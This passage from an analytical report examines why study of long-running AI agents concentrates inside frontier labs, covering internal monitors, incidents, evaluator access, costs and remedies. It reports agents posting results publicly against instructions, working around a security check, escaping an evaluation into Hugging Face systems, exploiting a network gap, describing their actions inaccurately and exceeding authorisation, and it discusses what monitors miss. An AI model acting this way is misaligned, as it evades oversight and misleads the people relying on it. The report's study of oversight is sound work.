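Laboratories have far more agent activity to study. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work on its main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The 180-run comparison used as an example earlier takes 2,520 agent-hours at 14 hours a run, which Anthropic's agents accumulate in about five minutes.

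Most of those agents are probably not in long runs. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic figures showing that Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before it returns to the user. Even the 99.9th percentile was just over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025. These figures don't measure the full length of runs on Anthropic's platform, because one session can contain many such stretches and internal use may differ. But even if only one agent in 1,000 were on a 14-hour task, 30 such tasks would be running at any moment, and Anthropic would collect 180 of these runs in three and a half days.

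The company also runs a monitor that screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

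Records of agents doing real work can show which failures happen in practice, including some that are too rare to appear in a few hundred test runs. They are not experiments, because the agents work on different tasks with different instructions, and nobody randomly assigns half of them to receive, for example, a reminder of the rules. But a laboratory can design an experiment around a failure it has seen in the records.

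OpenAI did something similar with its long-horizon model. In one incident, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it followed a public contest's instructions to post them online. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and worked around a security check that blocked it. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the check.

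OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to consider the whole run, because a sequence of steps can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. It built such a monitor, recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and ran the model in them again. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that the ones they missed were of low severity. OpenAI acknowledges that it couldn't recreate the situations perfectly and that the model doesn't necessarily make the same choice twice.

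An outside group would have had no access to the model or the original sessions, so it could not have run this test or tried OpenAI's other remedy of training the model to remember instructions over long runs. OpenAI says the retrained model stayed aligned for longer. Outsiders can add reminders to a closed model or change its scaffold, but they usually can't retrain it to test whether training caused the problem.

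Outsiders also depend on the company to learn what happened in an incident. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and others investigated, but they needed OpenAI's records to establish what the agents had done and why, because the agents had been running in OpenAI's own evaluation.

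Outside reviewers are in a similar position even when nothing has gone wrong. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR notes that the report relies substantially on evidence that isn't public, including internal tests and monitoring.

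This gap may narrow. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access like that of the six METR researchers mentioned earlier. OpenAI said in September that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and it released six at the time. Embedded evaluators could choose what to look for in the records, while readers of incident reports see only what the company has decided to describe.

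### Evidence that company priorities differ

We know of no study that compares company and academic research on long-running agents topic by topic, so the evidence is indirect.

In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research that AI carried out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

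The figures suggest that safety is a small part of Anthropic's research computing, but they reveal little about which safety questions the company studies. They cover a single week, and Anthropic categorized the work itself. Some safety work needs less computing than training a model, so a small share of computing doesn't necessarily mean a small share of staff or attention. 6% of a frontier laboratory's research computing could also be more than any university group has.

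Release schedules give companies a reason to prefer questions they can answer quickly. A single run like the Dublin project lasts about as long as the usual gap between Opus releases.

Product failures also shape what companies study. OpenAI built its new evaluations from incidents in its own use of the model. Its other measures (a monitor that can pause a session, better tools for users to inspect long sessions, and training against unwanted actions) help make the model fit for use. This is sensible safety work, and it probably reduces harm sooner than an academic paper would. But the evaluations could not have included failures that OpenAI's staff didn't notice or that arise only in other companies' scaffolds.

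Companies also control what they publish and when. OpenAI described its long-horizon incidents on 20 July, after fixing the problems it found and several weeks after restoring access. Waiting may have been the responsible choice, since an earlier report could have revealed exploitable weaknesses. But it also meant that outside researchers learned of the failures only after OpenAI had interpreted them.

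The problem extends beyond safety research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that public evidence on how far AI is automating AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so direct evidence has to come from inside the companies.

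Some questions also offer no company an obvious commercial reason to study them. A company has little to gain from publishing a careful comparison in which a competitor's agent follows instructions better than its own. Menon and colleagues, whose work was not meant to inform a lab's release decision, tested how several companies' models behave when they take over from an agent that has already drifted from its goal. Such handovers happen between companies. OpenAI's model posted its result publicly without permission, and the post stayed online long enough for other contestants to copy it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the post and built on it to produce one of the later record entries. It isn't clear which company would be responsible for studying how one agent's unauthorised output affects another company's agent.

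### Evidence that company priorities overlap with outsiders'

Laboratories also have strong reasons to look for long-run failures. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model was meant to do more complex tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help. In internal tests it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without checking first.

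Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the trade-off behind the decision. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up on difficult tasks less often than earlier models did, but a model that keeps going is also more likely to continue when it should stop and ask. Safety researchers outside the company would want to study this same problem, which led OpenAI to hold back a planned product release. The company also says it will investigate what made the new model worse, which is more than it needs to know to decide whether to release it.

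OpenAI has a commercial reason to care, since few customers would want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The case is therefore good evidence that companies will act on failures their customers would notice, but weaker evidence that they will act on failures that do no visible harm, such as a slow drift in an agent's choices that still produces acceptable work.

It is also only one case, and it became public because OpenAI talked about it. Outsiders can't count the times a test found a problem and the company released the model anyway. OpenAI hasn't said how long its test runs were, so they may not have been long. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the bar is especially high for models released to users, which suggests a lower bar for internal use, where the long-horizon incidents happened.

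In a later incident, on 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused most tool-using work with its most capable models. This expensive response again suggests that the company takes such failures seriously once it finds them.

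Outside evaluators also test whether agents stay within their authority, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint reports that AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1 Astra, would carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, and found it more likely to do so than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

Companies sometimes publish results that make their own models look bad. Anthropic broadcast Claude's attempt to play Pokémon, during which Claude was stuck in one place for about 80 hours. It also reported that the shop in Project Vend at first lost a lot of money through poor planning and excessive discounts. But these failures are more amusing than alarming, and a company might be slower to publish a failure that exposed it to legal action.

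In the table, four of the six projects by Anthropic and OpenAI mainly measured capability, as did ten of the 12 by everyone else. The sample is small and unevenly selected, but it gives no sign that outsiders with the means to do a long run favour studying behaviour more than the laboratories do.

Outside researchers do study safety questions about agent behaviour directly, but rarely in long runs. Arike, Menon and their colleagues studied goal drift, SCARBench tests for forgotten rules, and *Governance Decay* tests compaction. None of these experiments needs an agent to work for days.

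The evidence suggests that companies and outside researchers both want to know whether agents stay within their instructions and report their work honestly. They differ more clearly in what they publish and in how much reason they have to study questions that don't affect a release or a customer.

### Questions that neither side appears to study

Laboratories may have answered some of these questions privately, but published answers are hard to find.

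One question is how the risk of a violation changes over a run. Anthropic's rate of one blocked decision in 47,000 is an average over all its agents, so the rate could change a lot during a run without the average showing it. Suppose that 99% of decisions come early in a run and that the monitor blocks one in 50,000 of them. For the overall rate to be one in 47,000, the monitor would have to block about one in 6,800 of the late decisions, more than seven times the early rate. Anthropic could check this without paying for new runs by sorting the blocked decisions in its existing records by step number and by the number of compactions before them.

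Another question is how much the monitors miss. The reported figures include how many decisions Anthropic's monitor blocked and how many transcripts reached a person, but not how many harmful transcripts went unflagged. To estimate that number, people would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, or the company would have to plant known violations and count how many the monitor caught. OpenAI's test on recreated situations partly does this, but it covers only failures that OpenAI already knew about.

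No one has published a study that repeats one week-long task often enough to estimate how often an agent misbehaves in it. MirrorCode comes closest among the projects in the table, with three attempts per task, but it measures whether the program works. Researchers could extend the 2,000-step experiment proposed earlier to a week of work, then repeat it with a different scaffold to see whether the scaffold matters. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest a similar test for their own project, running the same agent on the same problem under several sets of rules.

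They would also like to compare the agent with humans, which they consider the experiment most likely to strengthen or overturn their findings. A person who spends ten weeks on one design problem may also cling to a familiar idea after a bold one fails. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the agent's caution is a weakness of current models or a normal response to a long, frustrating project.

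A model that learns from tasks lasting minutes has little use for goals that extend over weeks. A last question is whether training on much longer tasks would lead models to pursue longer-term goals or just make them better at remembering instructions. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models on short and long tasks and compare how they behave in the same long run. Only a group that can train capable models could do this, and it might have to delay a product to do it properly.

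## How much of the concentration cost explains, and what would change it

Answering some of these questions requires company records that outsiders can't buy. Cost is one of several possible reasons frontier laboratories know more about long runs than anyone else.

Anthropic and OpenAI ran only six of the 18 published projects in the earlier table. They lead instead in work that outsiders can't see, including the everyday activity of their own agents and runs of unreleased models.

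### Two tests of the cost explanation

Outside groups that have money do long runs, as we would expect if money is what keeps other outsiders from doing them. Epoch AI's longest MirrorCode run lasted 19 days, the Erdős attempts with GPT-6 Astra cost over $220,000, and AISI has used more than 100 million tokens in a single run. University groups have mostly done smaller studies, such as ResearchGym's 15 runs.

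But the well-funded groups spent this money mainly on measuring capability. At the price of the gotree run, distinguishing a 10% violation rate from a 30% one costs about $30,000. The Erdős money would have paid for seven such comparisons, yet neither Epoch AI nor METR has published one on runs of that length. They may just need more time, since METR planned to start tracking unintended behaviour systematically in 2026 and much of its new funding arrived only this year.

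Cheap open-weight models provide a second test of whether token prices are the main obstacle. In Li and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $4.30 per run on tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. At that price, the same comparison of 120 runs would cost $516. If token prices were the main obstacle, there should be many studies like this, but they are hard to find. SCARBench and the goal-drift experiments included open-weight models, but only in short runs.

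There are other possible reasons for the gap. Weaker models may fail at a task before any interesting behaviour appears, and someone still has to build the task and check 120 transcripts. Some studies may also have been missed, because nobody has searched for them systematically. Cost explains why a university laboratory doesn't run the newest closed models for days at a time, dozens of times over, but not why so few people run cheap models for a few hours to see whether they keep to a rule.

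### The newest models are not for sale

Access appears to be the main obstacle to studying unreleased models. Outside groups can't run them however much money they have, and studies would start when a company gave permission, without any new funding. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. No outside group could buy a run on any of them. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5.

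Outside research does happen when companies grant access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

Companies also restrict some models they have announced. Anthropic limits who can use Mythos 5, OpenAI said in September that only a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities, and Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon. These limits probably reduce misuse, but they also keep most outsiders from studying how an agent with those abilities behaves over a long run.

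Researchers can also lose access to a model. Claude Fable 5, which outside researchers used in CEO-Bench, was suspended for about 18 days in 2026. Anyone who needed more runs of it had to wait or switch to another model, regardless of budget. A 19-day run under way at the time would have taken about twice as long, if the researchers could resume it at all.

Restricted access can't explain the shortage of long behaviour studies on models that anyone can buy, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

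### Records of real use stay inside companies

If missing records were the main cause, a small team with a small budget should learn a lot as soon as a company gives it access. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is close to a test of this. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). At $120 an hour, their time on site was worth about $17,000. They studied hundreds of agents acting together in a real attack, something no outside group could have paid to reproduce.

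However, the researchers depended on OpenAI for the evidence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the visit was originally planned for two days, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps.

Outsiders also can't tell how many incidents OpenAI's six published reports leave out. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general sued the company in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state may count incidents differently from OpenAI.

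Tests don't fully replace such records. In a passage Ftrain quotes, Anthropic notes that METR's time-horizon tests involve no human interaction or real-world consequences, whereas in practice Claude stops to ask for feedback and users interrupt it. An outside group would have to recruit its own users to study those interruptions.

### Few people can do the work

If skilled staff were the scarcest resource, groups with money would struggle to spend it well, and cheaper tokens would change little. METR fits this description, as CNBC (2026) reports that it has fewer than 50 full-time staff and is still struggling to hire despite its new funding.

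The Hugging Face investigation ran into the same limit. The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had far worse judgement than people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident, and that the team lacked good methods for overseeing many agents working together.

More staff would not immediately fix the lack of methods. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that researchers can't yet evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that moving from single models to groups of agents adds sources of variation.

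This explanation is partly about cost, because AI companies can outbid nonprofits and universities for the same people. Checking long transcripts can also cost more than producing them, so a funder who paid only for the tokens could leave the larger expense uncovered.

### Academic careers reward quick papers

If career incentives were the main cause, university researchers would choose designs that finish quickly even when long runs were cheap. Nonprofits, whose staff don't need papers for a doctorate or tenure, would do more of the long runs.

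The published work broadly fits an explanation based on career incentives. University groups contributed to many of the short tests of drift and forgotten rules, while Epoch AI and AISI ran some of the longest experiments. But short tests are also cheaper, so cost could explain the same pattern.

Safdar and Saadeldin's project is a better test because their agent's tokens probably cost only a few hundred dollars. The project took ten weeks, about 5% of a four-year doctorate, and produced a single run. A student could fit that in, but would be risking that time on one result that reviewers might consider anecdotal. We know of no survey of why academics avoid long runs, so the evidence for this explanation is the weakest of the four.

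### What the companies pledged and what they have done

The companies' main response to the access problem is to let outside evaluators work inside them. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to do this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic has so far gone further. In October it gave the six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. METR can therefore study how Anthropic's own agents behave but not what happens in customers' sessions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has much narrower access, for reviewing one part of a risk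 report.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers and whether they have tried to do so in internal use.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.
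- Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment evaluations in a six-week pilot due to start in early December.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's part matters most for research on long runs. METR will have monitoring records and transcripts from training and testing, and it can run its own experiments on saved versions of the model. However, OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed.

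This is less than Altman promised. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The nonprofit Transluce itself says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

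### Who pays and who decides what to publish

Anthropic directly pays Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, for its work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Transluce, like METR, is taking no payment from the company it assesses, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs.

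Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. For now, it pays Accenture, an evaluator that is also its business partner. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

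Publication has caused more conflict. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions. It can still require narrow redactions in METR's reports, though METR may question those redactions in public. Anthropic also keeps the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve the full text.

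Redactions can still remove most of the evidence. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI speeds up the company's research, in a project separate from the embedded programme. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help others speed up too. His reason is plausible, but readers have to take METR's main conclusions partly on trust.

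Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce will have access to at least one internal model but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will see those results, but outside researchers, who can't buy access to those models, won't.

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

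The evaluators depend on the companies even without a contract. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that they stood by their Hugging Face findings. But they also said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

### What each remedy would fix

The table compares five remedies. Staff time costs $120 an hour, and the other costs use the prices and run lengths from earlier examples.

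| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger credits and higher rate limits | Universities' token bills and some delays | Checking, unreleased models, internal records | $45,000 for a 180-run comparison |
| Shared public runs | Repeated spending on the same runs | Questions that need a different task or condition | $225,000 a year |
| Government computing | Hardware for open-weight models | Access to closed models | $175,000 a year per server |
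| Access to internal records | Evidence about real failures | Controlled comparisons, redactions | $132,000 for one review |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Access to records and some unreleased models | Independence, publication limits, staff shortages | $500,000 for a team of six for four months |

Larger credits are the most direct remedy for cost. A hundred awards of $45,000 would cost $4.5 million at list prices, and companies would probably pay less to provide the tokens. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest an average of at least $400 million a year in evaluation. Awards should also fund staff to check the transcripts.

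At last year's rate of five Opus releases, the $225,000 for shared runs would pay for 180 runs of each new model. If 50 groups used the transcripts, the cost would be $4,500 per group per year. The organisers would have to decide in advance which conditions to include, such as running half the agents with a reminder of the rules.

Governments could provide computing for many long agent experiments at low cost. A server with eight H100 chips, shared by 20 agents, could complete about 12,500 14-hour runs in a year, or about 380 19-day runs, assuming the model fits on one server and the agents don't slow each other down. However, few researchers do long behaviour studies with open-weight models even where tokens cost very little, so more hardware may not change much unless it comes with staff and ready-made tasks.

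A review of internal records mostly costs staff time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's work at Anthropic at about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, which comes to $132,000. The narrower task suggested earlier, sorting Anthropic's blocked decisions by step number, would cost about $19,000 in staff time if it took two evaluators two weeks.

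Embedding evaluators addresses the most causes at once, but qualified people are the scarcest resource. The six METR employees at Anthropic are more than a tenth of METR's full-time staff, and they can't do public research at the same time. At $120 an hour, $400 million a year would pay for about 1,600 full-time evaluators, more than 30 times as many people as METR employs, so much of the money would first have to go on training.

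None of the five remedies changes who chooses the evaluators, but legislation could. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, includes a role for independent verification organisations, which the government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. California has already passed two laws on such organisations. Andrew Freedman, whose policy nonprofit Fathom promotes the idea, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping".

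Licensing still leaves open who pays the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie point to Germany's inspection associations, the first of which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs joined together after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865. An association with many members depends less on any one of them, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so evaluators funded only by them would still depend heavily on each one.
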